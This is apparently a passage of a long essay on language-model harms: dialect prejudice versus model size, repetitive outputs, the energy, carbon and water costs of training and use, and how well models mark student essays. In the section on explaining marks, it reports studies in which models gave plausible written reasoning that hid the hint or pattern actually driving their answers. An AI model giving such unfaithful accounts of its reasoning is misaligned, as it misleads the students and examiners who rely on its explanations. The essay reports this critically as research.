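Dialect alone also changed the models' decisions. They matched speakers of African American English more often with less prestigious jobs, such as cook or guard, and less often with jobs such as professor. In imaginary trials, which were unlike real ones because the only evidence was something the defendant had said, the models convicted 68.7% of the time when the statement was in the dialect and 62.1% when it was in standard English. For defendants guilty of murder, they chose death over life in prison 27.7% of the time for dialect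 and 22.8% for standard English.

Hofmann and colleagues then compared different sizes of GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, with the same design and training data within each family. Larger models were better at processing African American English and showed less overt prejudice but more covert prejudice. This is limited evidence about today's models, because the largest T5 had 3 billion parameters and the published trend groups models from different families into four size classes, with only one model in the highest class.

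Later training didn't solve the problem. GPT-3.5, which OpenAI trained with human feedback, had far more favourable overt associations than GPT-3, which had no such training, but their covert associations were about equally negative.

Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, provide a better test of size by comparing a smaller and a larger model from each of four newer families, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. The models read matching passages in standard German and a dialect, then made choices such as which writer should apply to be a psychiatrist and which a farmworker. Across six traits, the larger model was significantly more biased in 22 of the 24 comparisons, and the other two showed no statistically significant difference. The bias score counts any agreement with a stereotype, including the idea that dialect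 speakers are friendly, so a higher score doesn't always mean a harsher judgement.

Bui and colleagues suggest that larger models pick up subtle prejudices because they encode more knowledge about the world. This fits an earlier study by Bai and colleagues, in which the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 tended to show more implicit bias than the 7-billion-parameter version, as described in *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026).

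The prejudice persists in more recent models, though the research showing this doesn't isolate the effect of size. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on 35 pairs of short texts. Every model was less likely to call a text professional when it was in African American English, by 77 percentage points on average. Some of that gap may arise because people often use "professional" to mean standard English. That explanation is less plausible for intelligence, on which 16 of the 19 models rated the dialect's speakers lower.

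By contrast, all 19 models rated people with typically Black names as slightly more hireable than people with typically white ones. Törnberg suspects that developers have corrected the bias that is easiest to check. An examining body that tested a marking model only by changing the names on essays could therefore conclude that the model was fair and miss how it treats dialect.

Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, found larger gaps when models rated the two versions of a tweet together than when they rated them separately. A school that asks a model to rank essays might therefore see more bias than one that asks it to mark each essay separately. Naming the dialect increased the bias further, as it usually did in the German study. So the fall in overt prejudice that Hofmann and colleagues found for race may not extend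 to dialects named in a prompt.

### Where size helps or makes little difference

Other tests of social bias don't show a consistent rise with model size. *CoBia* (2025) compared five sizes of Qwen2.5, from 3 to 72 billion parameters, and found no clear link between size and bias. The 32-billion-parameter version did best, for no obvious reason.

Some models that handle both images and text become less biased as they get larger. *AesBiasBench* (2025) found that bias fell steadily in InternVL2.5 between 1 and 38 billion parameters, and suggested that broader training data might be partly responsible. In *Melange* (2026), larger Qwen2.5-VL models were fairer, but InternVL3.5 showed no clear trend. *Edu-MMBias* (2026), which used educational settings, found that bias fell with size in the LLaVA family but peaked at 8 billion parameters in Qwen3-VL. Goldberg's point that small models can also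 be prejudiced clearly holds.

Small models can also look fairer than they are. In *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention*, Paxton, Wuraola and Thakker (2026) tested models on questions that sometimes lack the information needed for an answer, in which case "unknown" is correct. Accuracy rose from 49% to 89% between the smallest and largest Qwen3 models tested, while bias followed no simple trend. They also compressed the models by storing parameters less precisely. One compressed model's rate of biased answers fell by 15 percentage points, but it also said "unknown" 16 points more often when the text did contain the answer. A low bias score that depends on declining to answer would be little reassurance about a model used for marking, which usually has to give a mark.

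The form of the question can affect measured bias more than model size does. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) looked for correlations between parameter count and bias. When models compared groups directly, 9 of 15 correlations were statistically significant, but when they judged each group alone, only 1 of 15 was. The models came from different families, so even the nine significant correlations don't show that size was the cause.

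### Similar answers and dominant views

Bender and colleagues warned in 2021 that language models would entrench already dominant views. This could happen if many people receive the same few ideas. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) put open-ended questions to more than 70 models, asking each question 50 times. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same question had an average similarity above 0.8, on a scale where unrelated answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Different models also gave similar answers. For example, most compared time to a river when asked for a metaphor about it.

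Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that answers to the same question are bound to resemble each other more than answers to different ones. They found that 20–32% of pairs of answers expressing different ideas still scored above 0.8 for similarity. Jiang and colleagues' pairs scored that high two or three times as often, so some of the effect remained. The river appeared in about 80% of the critics' own set of answers, but it was a favourable example because time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. Changing the prompt made answers more varied.

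Neither study collected answers from people, so they can't show whether models are more repetitive than a group of human writers. They also can't show that people who use models begin to write alike, which would require comparing writing done with and without a model's help.

Jiang and colleagues collected people's opinions of the models' answers, with 25 people judging each example. Models used as judges matched human ratings less well where people's preferences differed. This is a reason for caution about using models to mark essays, since examiners also disagree about unusual ones. It doesn't show which groups' opinions the models reflect.

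The evidence therefore partly supports the 2021 prediction. New models still reproduce old prejudices about dialect, and models favour a few common ideas. It is not yet known whether this entrenches those views in society, and the role of model size varies with the type of harm.

| Harm | Direction as parameters increase | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Word-for-word memorisation | Rises within most families | Strong up to 32 billion parameters, though repetition and training choices also matter |
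| Covert prejudice against dialect | Rises in most comparisons | Fairly strong up to 72 billion parameters |
| Overt prejudice against African Americans | Falls | Moderate, and mostly from older models |
| Bias in tests that name social groups | No consistent direction | Moderate, because results depend on the wording and on how often models decline to answer |
| Bias in models that handle images and text | Falls in some families but not others | Moderate |
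| Similar answers to open questions | Unknown | Weak, with no comparison of sizes within a family |
| Favouring some groups' opinions | Unknown | Weak |

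## What measurements of energy, carbon and water show

Environmental impact was the first risk that Bender and colleagues discussed in 2021, before any risks from training text. It is also, in principle, the easiest to measure, because measuring electricity use doesn't require understanding what a model has learned. But the companies that have the data usually don't publish it, so outsiders have to estimate how much electricity is used.

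### From chips to tonnes of carbon

Two formulas are enough for a basic estimate of training:

energy (kWh) = hours × number of chips × average watts per chip × overhead ÷ 1,000

carbon (tonnes) = energy (kWh) × kilograms of CO₂ per kWh ÷ 1,000

The overhead is the data centre's total energy use divided by the energy that reaches its computers. An overhead of 1.10 means that cooling and other services add 10% to the computers' energy use. Carbon figures usually include other greenhouse gases, converted to the amount of CO₂ with the same warming effect.

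Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, estimated the energy use and carbon emissions of training GPT-3. OpenAI had published the number of arithmetic operations in the training run, 3.14 × 10²³. It told the team that each chip performed 24.6 trillion operations a second and drew 330 watts, including memory and fans, and that the data centre used 1.10 times as much energy as its computing equipment alone. The run therefore took about 3.55 million chip-hours, or 14.8 days on 10,000 chips, and used 1,287 MWh. The team had no carbon figure for the data centre, so it used the American average of 0.429 kg per kWh and arrived at 552 tonnes, about as much as a passenger jet emits on three return flights between San Francisco and New York.

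The energy estimate doesn't depend on the number of chips, since half as many would take twice as long, but it depends heavily on how fast they actually run. *Carbontracker* (2020) estimated GPT-3's energy use by assuming that the chips ran at their top speed of 130 trillion operations a second. The result was 189 MWh, about a seventh of the later figure, mostly because the chips actually ran at about a fifth of that speed.

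### The dispute over 284 tonnes

The 2021 critique relied on an older estimate that was too high. *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019) estimated the emissions from a "neural architecture search" at Google, in which a program tried 15,000 network designs to find a better one for translation. Google had reported that the search took 979 million training steps. A large translation model took 84 hours to run 300,000 steps on eight Nvidia chips, so at that speed the search would have taken about 274,000 hours. With a data-centre overhead factor of 1.58 and the average carbon intensity of the American grid, this came to 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent.

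Patterson's team included everyone who had run the search, and it arrived at a very different figure.

| Assumptions | Tonnes |
|---|---|
| Full-size model on eight Nvidia chips in an average data centre | 284 |
| The small stand-in model that Google really used, on one Nvidia chip | 15.2 |
| The same stand-in on Google's own chips, in its Georgia data centre | 3.2 |

To save money, Google had tested the designs on a smaller model and with an eighth as much text per step, which explains the first drop. Google's chips also did about three times as much work per unit of energy, and its data centre had an overhead of only 1.10.

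Strubell and colleagues also listed the search on Google's chips, at 32,623 hours, but left its carbon column blank because Google hadn't published how much power the chips drew. With the 208 watts that Patterson and colleagues later reported, the 2019 method gives about 4.6 tonnes, which is close to the right answer.

The 284 tonnes was an estimate for a whole design search, but many people also took it as the emissions from training one model. Strubell and colleagues put the emissions from training the large translation model, without the search, at 192 pounds (87 kg). A search happens once, and other projects can reuse its result. According to Patterson and colleagues, the design this search found saved 48.5 tonnes of emissions when Google trained the chatbot Meena.

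The best-known number in the 2021 paper's environmental section was therefore about 88 times too high. But the paper's list of large models included GPT-3, and training GPT-3 had emitted nearly twice as much as the mistaken figure, so the correction did little to show that training was harmless. Google also had an interest in the outcome. Patterson's co-authors included Jeff Dean, who had complained that the 2021 paper ignored recent work on saving energy, and outsiders couldn't check the company's measurements. Patterson's team concluded that developers should publish their energy use because it is so difficult to reconstruct afterwards.

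### Parameters, computation and location

The same paper gives some of the best evidence on whether size is the problem.

| Model | Parameters | Share used for each token | Operations (× 10²¹) | Energy (MWh) | Carbon (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meena | 2.6 billion | 100% | 112 | 232 | 96 |
| T5 | 11 billion | 100% | 41 | 86 | 47 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 100% | 314 | 1,287 | 552 |
| GShard | 619 billion | 0.25% | 13 | 24 | 5 |
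| Switch Transformer | 1.5 trillion | 0.1% | 82 | 179 | 72 |

The smallest model used more energy than the largest, so parameter count is a poor guide to energy use. The amount of computation is a much better one. Google's four models all used about 2 MWh per 10²¹ operations, while GPT-3, which ran on different chips, used about 4 MWh. Energy use therefore also depends on how a model computes, as Goldberg argued.

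Computation depends on the training corpus as well. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per token for each active parameter. By that rule, training Olmo 3, with 32 billion parameters and roughly 6 trillion tokens, took nearly four times as many operations as training GPT-3, although Olmo 3 has less than a fifth as many parameters. Newer chips do more computation per unit of energy, so Olmo 3 didn't necessarily use four times the electricity. Scale does increase the resources needed for training if "scale" means active parameters multiplied by tokens.

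Where a model is trained can affect its emissions as much as any of these factors. Training BLOOM, an open multilingual model with 176 billion parameters, used 433 MWh, and training Meta's OPT used 324 MWh. But BLOOM's training emitted 25 tonnes and OPT's emitted 70, according to *BLOOM* (2022). The electricity supply explains the difference. *LLaMA* (2023) gives emissions of 0.057 kg per kWh for BLOOM's grid and 0.231 for OPT's. On the American grid assumed for GPT-3, BLOOM's training would have emitted about 186 tonnes.

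### What training figures leave out

BLOOM's developers also tried to count more than the training run itself. Their total was about 81 tonnes:

- 25 tonnes from the electricity used in training
- 45 tonnes from equipment that was switched on but idle
- 11 tonnes from manufacturing the equipment

The usual formula would have captured less than a third of this. In two small experiments in *How to estimate carbon footprint when training deep learning models* (2023), an idle computer used 73% and 84% as much energy as it did when training for the same length of time.

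These proportions won't hold everywhere. Manufacturing made up 14% of BLOOM's total partly because its electricity was clean. If all the electricity had come from the average American grid, manufacturing would have been about 2% of a much larger total.

Failed runs and experiments are harder to count. Strubell and colleagues found 4,789 training jobs in the logs of one of their own projects, run over about six months. Together they took about 2,000 times as long as training one model. That ratio can't apply to the largest models, because nobody could afford it. Patterson and colleagues cite a project whose exploratory work used about as many resources as its final run, so including it would only double the figure. *OLMo* (2024) lists further omissions from its own estimate, including the transport and disposal of hardware, water, mining, and all use of the model after training.

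Developers of closed models mostly don't publish even basic figures for their carbon emissions. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) estimates that training the open models on Hugging Face has produced between 10,000 and 100,000 tonnes of emissions in total, and suggests that training closed models has probably produced more.

### The cost of an answer

A developer trains a model once, but people may use it billions of times. Google's *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025) found that in May 2025 the median text prompt to its Gemini apps caused 0.03 grams of emissions and used 0.26 millilitres of water, about five drops. Emissions per prompt had fallen 44-fold in a year. At 0.03 grams each, about 18 billion prompts would match the 552 tonnes from training GPT-3. A service that answered a billion prompts a day would reach that number in under three weeks.

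The low figure is plausible for a short question, but it is limited in three ways. First, it is a median, and calculating total energy use requires the average. If 99 prompts use one unit of energy each and the hundredth uses 1,000, the median is 1 and the average is about 11.

Second, the figure covers answering text prompts and excludes training. It says nothing about making videos, for example.

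Third, the figures for electricity emissions are "market-based", so they reflect the power Google has contracted to buy and not just what the local grid supplies. According to Patterson and colleagues, the usual accounting rules let a company offset electricity used in Georgia in July by buying clean energy in Montana in November. Google credits its more efficient models for the fall in emissions, but buying more clean energy would also lower the figure.

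The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, reports a similar improvement across the industry. Energy per AI task is falling at least tenfold a year, according to the agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The agency estimates that replacing every conventional web search with a simple AI query would use less than 4 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, under 1% of what data centres use. But it also says that generating video, reasoning at length, or working through a task as an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query.

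That range matters to an examining body that uses a model to mark essays. If marking an essay had the same footprint as Google's median prompt, a million essays would cause 30 kg of emissions and use 260 litres of water. If the model reasoned at length about each essay and used 1,000 times as much energy, the emissions would be about 30 tonnes, roughly as much as 25 passengers' return flights between San Francisco and New York. The examining body would learn more about its footprint from how long the model reasons than from how many parameters it has.

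### Why the total keeps rising

Data centres, which run websites, storage and video streaming as well as AI, used about 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, enough to train GPT-3 some 377,000 times. That was 1.5% of the world's electricity, by the IEA's count. Demand from data centres grew by 17% that year, compared with 3% for electricity as a whole, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Demand from centres built mainly for AI grew by 50%.

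The IEA's main projection for data centres' electricity use in 2030 is 950 TWh, about 3% of world demand. A newer projection, from November 2026, is roughly 1,000 TWh if governments follow their stated policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). In the 950 TWh projection, AI-focused centres more than triple their use, to about 465 TWh, and account for at least two-thirds of the growth. Shortages of memory chips, gas turbines and grid connections are preventing faster growth for now.

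Total energy use can rise even when every kind of task uses less energy. Suppose people send 1,000 simple queries in one year, each using one unit of energy, for a total of 1,000 units. The next year, every kind of task needs only a tenth as much energy, but people send 3,000 requests. If all of these were simple queries, the total would fall to 300 units. But if 12 of them are agent tasks, each using 1,000 times as much energy as a simple query, those 12 use 1,200 units and the other 2,988 use about 299. The total then rises by 50%, even though the median query uses a tenth as much energy as the year before.

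The numbers in the example roughly match the IEA's figures for 2025, when major providers had about three times as many active users as a year earlier. Nobody has comprehensive statistics on how people use AI, though, so the share of agent tasks is a guess. Efficiency gains may also contribute to the growth, because people use a service more when it gets cheaper. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) likewise attributes the projected growth to new ways of using AI.

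Volume of use, especially the spread of longer tasks, therefore explains the growing burden better than model size does. Size still has some effect, since a model with more active parameters needs more energy for each token, and the agent tasks became practical only as models got more capable. Bender and colleagues noted in 2021 that using a model might take far more energy than training it. Their environmental argument would have been stronger if they had built it around that point.

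### Who bears the costs

Bender and colleagues also asked whether it was fair for people in the Maldives, threatened by rising seas, or the 800,000 people affected by floods in Sudan to bear the environmental harm of English language models. They pointed out that nobody was building similar models for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic.

Patterson and colleagues replied with the example of GShard, a translation model covering 100 languages. It improved translation most for languages with little text online, such as Yoruba. Its training emissions come to about two milligrams for each of two billion potential users. This is a good answer to the claim that large models benefit only people who are already well served, but dividing emissions by the number of users doesn't show who is harmed by them.

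Data centres cause a small share of climate damage. The IEA expects their emissions to double to around 350 million tonnes by 2035, or about 2% of emissions from the world's electricity. A tonne emitted by a data centre does the same harm to a flooded village in Sudan as a tonne emitted by a steelworks. The argument that emissions are unfair to poorer countries therefore applies to rich countries' emissions in general, including those from AI.

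Local costs are more closely tied to AI. A large AI centre can use as much electricity as 100,000 households, and the largest under construction could use as much as 2 million. Whether this raises the neighbours' bills depends on the local system. A large, steady customer can lower prices where there is spare capacity, because it shares the fixed costs of power stations and lines. Where supply is tight, somebody has to pay for new ones. Data centres often ask for a bigger connection than they need at first, so a utility may build a line for a centre that uses only half of it for years. Regulators decide whether the centre or nearby households pay for the unused half. Residents sometimes stop a project before then, and 20 American projects were blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025.

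Some developers also burn gas on site because grid connections are slow. The IEA estimates that 15 to 27 gigawatts of this on-site generation could be powering data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. Gas turbines give off nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs, so neighbours may breathe pollution that would otherwise have come from a distant power station. Their exposure depends on the turbines, the filters and the wind, and can't be worked out from a carbon total.

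Water poses the same difficulty. At Google's rate, a billion prompts a day would use 260 cubic metres, roughly what several hundred households use in a day. That would have little effect on a city beside a large river but might matter in a small town during a drought. Google says it limits its water use where supplies are under stress. A town would need daily figures for its own data centre, and for the power stations that supply it, to check whether those limits are enough.

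## How well language models mark students' work

Soon after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, a team based mainly at Cambridge looked at what large models could do for language learners (Caines, Benedetto and colleagues, 2023, *On the application of Large Language Models for language teaching*). The team shared some of the concerns about scale, noting that models' climate impact was growing with their size and that the trend towards larger models had worsened an existing bias towards English. They wanted evidence that the new models were enough of an improvement to justify the extra computing. Cambridge University Press & Assessment, which runs English exams, supported the work.

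The team had already tried using GPT-3 to help write reading tests. An expert wrote prompts that named a genre and the main points, then accepted or rejected each text the model produced. The accepted texts went into a pool with texts by human authors. Question writers chose texts from the pool, edited them and added a multiple-choice question to each. They knew some texts came from a model, but not which ones.

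Large language models did less well at estimating how difficult a question is. Exam writers usually measure difficulty by trying questions on learners, which is slow. Smaller models such as BERT, trained on questions of known difficulty, were already the best at estimating difficulty from a question's wording. ChatGPT sometimes rated a question as harder for proficient learners than for beginners.

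GPT models scored below existing systems in automatic tests of grammar correction because they rewrote too much. In small trials, human judges preferred the rewritten sentences, which were more fluent. But a fluent rewrite may not help learners if it replaces what they were trying to say, and human correctors are instructed to change as little as possible.

Marking had the weakest results. Caines and colleagues cited an experiment by Mizumoto and Eguchi, who had GPT-3.5 mark 12,000 essays by learners of English. Its agreement with the reference marks was 0.388, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A program that used 45 measurable features of the writing, such as the variety of its vocabulary, did better, and combining the two gave an agreement of 0.605. Because a mark can affect someone's education and career, Caines and colleagues wanted developers to start with low-stakes uses, such as practice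 and placement tests, and to keep a human involved.

### What kappa measures

Those figures are values of quadratic weighted kappa, the usual measure of agreement in this field:

κ = 1 − (Σ *wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ*) ÷ (Σ *wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ*), where *wᵢⱼ* = (*i* − *j*)²

*Oᵢⱼ* is the number of essays that got mark *i* from one marker and *j* from the other. *Eᵢⱼ* is the number we would expect if each marker gave out the same total of each mark as before but assigned them to essays at random. Squaring the difference between the two marks makes a two-point disagreement count four times as much as a one-point disagreement.

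Suppose an examiner and a model each mark 100 essays. The numbers expected by chance are in brackets.

| | Model gives 3 | Model gives 4 | Model gives 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner gives 3 | 10 (4) | 10 (12) | 0 (4) | 20 |
| Examiner gives 4 | 10 (12) | 40 (36) | 10 (12) | 60 |
| Examiner gives 5 | 0 (4) | 10 (12) | 10 (4) | 20 |
| Total | 20 | 60 | 20 | 100 |

Forty essays differ by one point, so the observed disagreement is 40. By chance, 48 essays would differ by one point and 8 by two, for a total of 48 + 8 × 4 = 80. Kappa is therefore 1 − 40/80, or 0.5.

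Suppose a second model gives every essay a 4. It also matches the examiner on 60 essays and is never more than a point out, but its kappa is zero because it gives good and bad essays the same mark. A supplier that advertises "within one point on 95% of essays" may be selling a model little better than this one.

### Current models against human markers

*Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviews 65 studies that had appeared by August 2025. Agreement between models and human raters, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.00 to 0.97, and many of the values were below 0.70, the level that testing researchers prefer for automated marking. Agreement tended to be higher on well-known public collections of essays than on ordinary classroom work, possibly because those essays, and perhaps their marks, were in the models' training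 data. Most of the studies (53 of 65) used essays in English, and only three concentrated on primary-school children.

*Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, October 2026) reports a larger test on more recent models. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash marked 761 psychology assignments from three British universities, all of which staff had already marked for students' degrees. The researchers used a fifth of the assignments to choose a prompt for each model and tested the models on the rest. The table gives the best single-model result on each measure.

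| University | Assignments tested | Kappa | Rank correlation | Same degree class as the human mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 106 | 0.609 | 0.671 | 62.3% |
| Nottingham | 138 | 0.409 | 0.456 | 56.5% |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 364 | 0.334 | 0.433 | 36.8% |

Rank correlation measures only whether two markers put the work in the same order. A 1997 study of marking on a psychology degree allows a rough comparison with people. It found correlations between first and second markers of 0.47 to 0.93 on compulsory units. The best model at Cambridge falls inside that range, and the best at the other two universities fall just below it. The low end of the range is an undemanding standard, since two markers who correlate at 0.47 often disagree badly. The 1997 study is also old, and each assignment in the new study had only one agreed human mark, so nobody knows how well two people would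 have agreed on the same work.

All three models bunched their marks around 60 out of 100. When the human marks for two assignments were 10 points apart, the models' marks were only 2.5 to 3 points apart on average. Work that humans marked below 50 got 11.6 points too many, and First-class work (70 or above) got 11.9 too few. At that rate, a 72 would become a 60, the lowest upper-second mark.

Some of this would happen with any second marker. An assignment with a very high mark probably had a slightly generous marker, so a second mark will tend to be lower. But if two people's marks are equally spread out and correlate at only 0.47, a 10-point gap in the first person's marks still corresponds, on average, to a 4.7-point gap in the second's. The gaps in the models' marks were much smaller than that.

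The bunching of Claude's marks was also hard to undo. Adding 3.9 points to every mark raised Claude's kappa from 0.393 to 0.459 and cut its average error from 7.4 points to 6.7. Stretching the marks as well, to match the spread of the human ones, raised kappa to 0.491 but increased the average error to 7.6 points, because it also magnified Claude's mistakes. An examining body that picked the method with the highest kappa could end up with less accurate marks.

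Universities use second markers to catch the first marker's mistakes, but a second model doesn't do this well. All three models erred in the same direction on 63.4% of assignments, compared with the 18.8% expected if their errors had been independent. Averaging their marks gave barely better results than using the best model alone. The models agreed with the human markers least at Manchester Metropolitan, even though that was where they agreed with one another most.

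### Changing the prompt or the model

Corsi and colleagues also tried 27 prompts with each model. Gemini's typical error ranged from 8.6 to 11.9 points depending on the prompt, while GPT's stayed between 8.8 and 9.5. Giving the models the university's full marking criteria made Gemini's marks less accurate and helped neither of the other models. Warning the models against bunching marks in the middle improved none of them. The best prompt also differed between universities, but this may be partly chance, because the researchers had as few as 27 assignments from one university for comparing prompts.

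Repeating the same request usually gave much the same mark. Each model marked 165 assignments five times, with the software set to avoid random choices. The most consistent model gave 99.4% of the assignments the same degree class every time. The least consistent did so for 86.7%, so the class it gave about one assignment in eight could depend on which run was used.

None of this measures what happens when a supplier replaces one version of a model with the next, which it may do without telling anyone. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 usually agreed with human markers better than GPT-3.5 did, so a new version may well mark better on average, but some students' marks could still move further from the right one. An examining body could check for this by testing every new version, before using it, on a few hundred essays that have trusted marks and are never published.

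### Students' backgrounds

Even when students' names are hidden, their writing may reveal their gender, race or first language. Corsi and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models could infer these traits from essays, and in which marks were most biased when the model had inferred correctly. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (Delikoura, Fung and Hui, 2025), a review of 70 studies, cites evidence that models give more positive assessments when a prompt contains a man's name than when it contains a woman's.

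A gap between two groups' average marks doesn't by itself show that a model is unfair, because human markers may have found the same gap. Suppose examiners give second-language writers an average of 3.6 and everyone else 4.2, while the model gives the same groups 3.3 and 4.2. The model's gap is 0.3 wider than the examiners', and that difference needs explaining. If the examiners are too hard on second-language writers, this comparison will miss their bias, and a model that agrees with them perfectly will reproduce it.

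Bunched marks also complicate the comparison. A model that pulls every mark towards the middle will look harsh on any group with many excellent essays and generous to any group with many weak ones, even if it can't tell the groups apart. In 2024, researchers at the testing organisation ETS had GPT-4o mark more than 13,000 American school essays. It gave lower marks than people did, and the gap was largest for essays by Asian American students, though nobody had told it the students' race. Bunching could produce that result if human markers had rated those essays especially highly. To rule it out, researchers have to compare essays from different groups that got the same human mark.

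The evidence on dialect is less direct because the best-known study, by Hofmann and colleagues, used tweets rather than exam essays. A mark scheme may legitimately reward standard English, in which case a dialect essay should lose those points and no others. An examining body could test this by having people rewrite the same essays in dialect and in standard English, then checking that the marks for argument stay the same.

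### False accusations of cheating

Schools also use software to judge whether a student wrote an essay. Caines and colleagues thought programs that detect machine-written text might be a useful extra defence against cheating in exams. Many early detectors measured how predictable a text was, in much the same way as error is measured in training, using −ln *p* for each token. Models tend to choose likely words, but people with a small vocabulary do too, and these detectors may mistake their writing for a machine's.

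In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford tested seven detectors of AI-written text on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an exam for people whose first language isn't English. On average the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of these essays as machine-written, but they almost always classified essays by American schoolchildren correctly. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the share flagged fell to about 12%.

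Detectors have improved since. Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas at the University of Chicago tested several in 2025, and the best made almost no mistakes on longer passages. The test passages came from sources such as news articles, reviews and CVs, so a school would still need evidence of how well detectors work on essays by language learners.

Even a low error rate can lead to many false accusations. Suppose 500 of 10,000 essays are machine-written, and a detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It will flag 450 essays correctly and 95 wrongly, so about one accusation in six is false. Most of the 95 could be by second-language writers, and the overall 1% rate wouldn't show it.

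Corsi and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which 88% of British undergraduates had used generative AI in preparing assessed work. Many universities allow some of these uses. Even a correct result from an AI detector can't show whether a student followed the rules, so a teacher would need other evidence, such as earlier drafts or a conversation about the essay.

### Whether anyone can explain a mark

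The first programs for marking essays were easy to explain. Project Essay Grade, from 1966, predicted marks from surface features such as word count, sentence length and punctuation. Suppose a program of this kind starts every essay at 1, adds half a point for every hundred words, adds 1 for varied vocabulary and takes off 0.5 for spelling mistakes. A 500-word essay with varied vocabulary and spelling mistakes gets 1 + 2.5 + 1 − 0.5 = 4. The student can see exactly how the program reached that mark, but the explanation is useless as advice about writing, because another 200 words of anything would raise the mark to 5.

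Language models' marks closely follow the surface of the writing, even though the models don't use a fixed list of features. Corsi and colleagues measured 33 features of each assignment, including its length, vocabulary and errors. Together with the university, these accounted for 32% to 36.5% of the variation in each model's marks but only 11.1% of the variation in human marks. Human marks contain more chance variation, which no feature can predict, but even if chance made up half the variation, the same factors would account for only about 22% of the rest. Assignments with complex sentences tended to get higher marks from the models, but sentence complexity had no detectable link to the human marks.

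These are correlations, so they don't prove that a model would reward longer sentences for their own sake. Researchers could test this by rewriting essays in simpler sentences, keeping the arguments the same, and having the model mark both versions.

Unlike a list of features, a language model can also write a reason for its mark. Caines and colleagues suggested showing a model an essay and its mark, and asking it to explain the mark using the mark scheme. The explanation might give a learner useful feedback, but it is a weak account of where the mark came from, because the mark comes first and may even come from a different program. A simple check would be to tell the model that an essay marked 4 had received a 2. If it argued just as convincingly for the 2, there would be little reason to trust its argument for the 4.

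Experiments on tasks other than marking give reason to expect this. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions preceded by worked examples in which the right answer was always A. The models then chose A more often, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible arguments for it that left out the pattern. In 2025 Anthropic slipped hints into questions given to models that reason at length. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet relied on a hint, its written reasoning included that fact about 25% of the time, compared with about 39% for DeepSeek R1. Newer models may disclose such influences more often. Still, if a student's dialect led a model to give a lower mark, the model could attribute the mark to weak organisation, and that explanation might be partly true.

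### What an appeal requires

A student may not need to know how a model arrived at a mark to appeal it. In Texas, for example, a computer program has marked written answers in state school tests since December 2023, with people reviewing a quarter of the scores. Officials say the program is not generative AI. Schools can ask for a person to mark an answer again, and requests about reading tests rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 64,489 in spring 2026 (Menchaca, 2026, *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*). The state raised more than 13,300 scores, about one for every five requests. The changes improved the official ratings of 11 districts and schools (Menchaca, 2026, *11 Texas districts, campuses to see A-F ratings increase*).

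The computer had given 58% of the scores that the state raised, and people had given the other 42%. These figures don't show that the computer was wrong more often than the human markers, because it marks most of the answers. Schools also chose which answers to send back, so nobody can work out either error rate from the figures.

In each of these corrections, a person read the answer, applied the mark scheme and gave a new score, without needing an explanation of the original one. To make that fair, an examining body has to keep the essay, use a marker who hasn't seen the model's mark, and give the student a reason based on the mark scheme. It also has to tell people that they can appeal, because a student whose school never asks keeps the wrong score. Allison Matney of the Texas Center for School Accountability attributed the rise in requests to schools finding out about the process.

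Re-marking settles one case at a time, though. If a model takes a point off every essay written in dialect, each successful appeal restores one student's point but leaves the fault in the model. To correct the other marks, the examining body would have to look for a pattern among the appeals it upheld, then re-mark similar essays by students who hadn't appealed.

### Whether valid marks are enough

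There is a good case that an examining body needs evidence that a language model's marks are valid, but doesn't need to know how the model computes them. A mark is valid if it reflects what the exam is supposed to measure. Examining bodies already rely on checking the marks that human examiners give, even though experienced examiners in the same department interpret the same criteria differently and may give reasons that are rationalisations.

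This argument is right for many uses, but a high kappa is not enough to support it. Two markers can agree on most essays while rewarding different things, and their marks will diverge when students change how they write. If students learn that a model gives higher marks for complex sentences, they will write more of them, and last year's agreement will no longer be good evidence that the marks are valid. Evidence for validity should therefore include tests that change one feature at a time, such as sentence length or dialect. These tests require access to the model but not an explanation of its parameters.

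The comparison with examiners is also weaker than it looks, because a model's quirks can affect far more students. An exam board employs hundreds of examiners, each marking a small share of the essays, so the effect of a harsh one is limited. A single model may mark every essay in the country, and a second model is likely to share many of its quirks. Models therefore need a larger and more varied trial than an examiner would face, repeated at each institution. A model's good results at Cambridge would have been a poor guide to how accurately it would mark at Manchester Metropolitan. Only about an eighth of the difference in average error between the two universities came from differences in the range of marks their students got.

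### The rules, and a failure in Massachusetts

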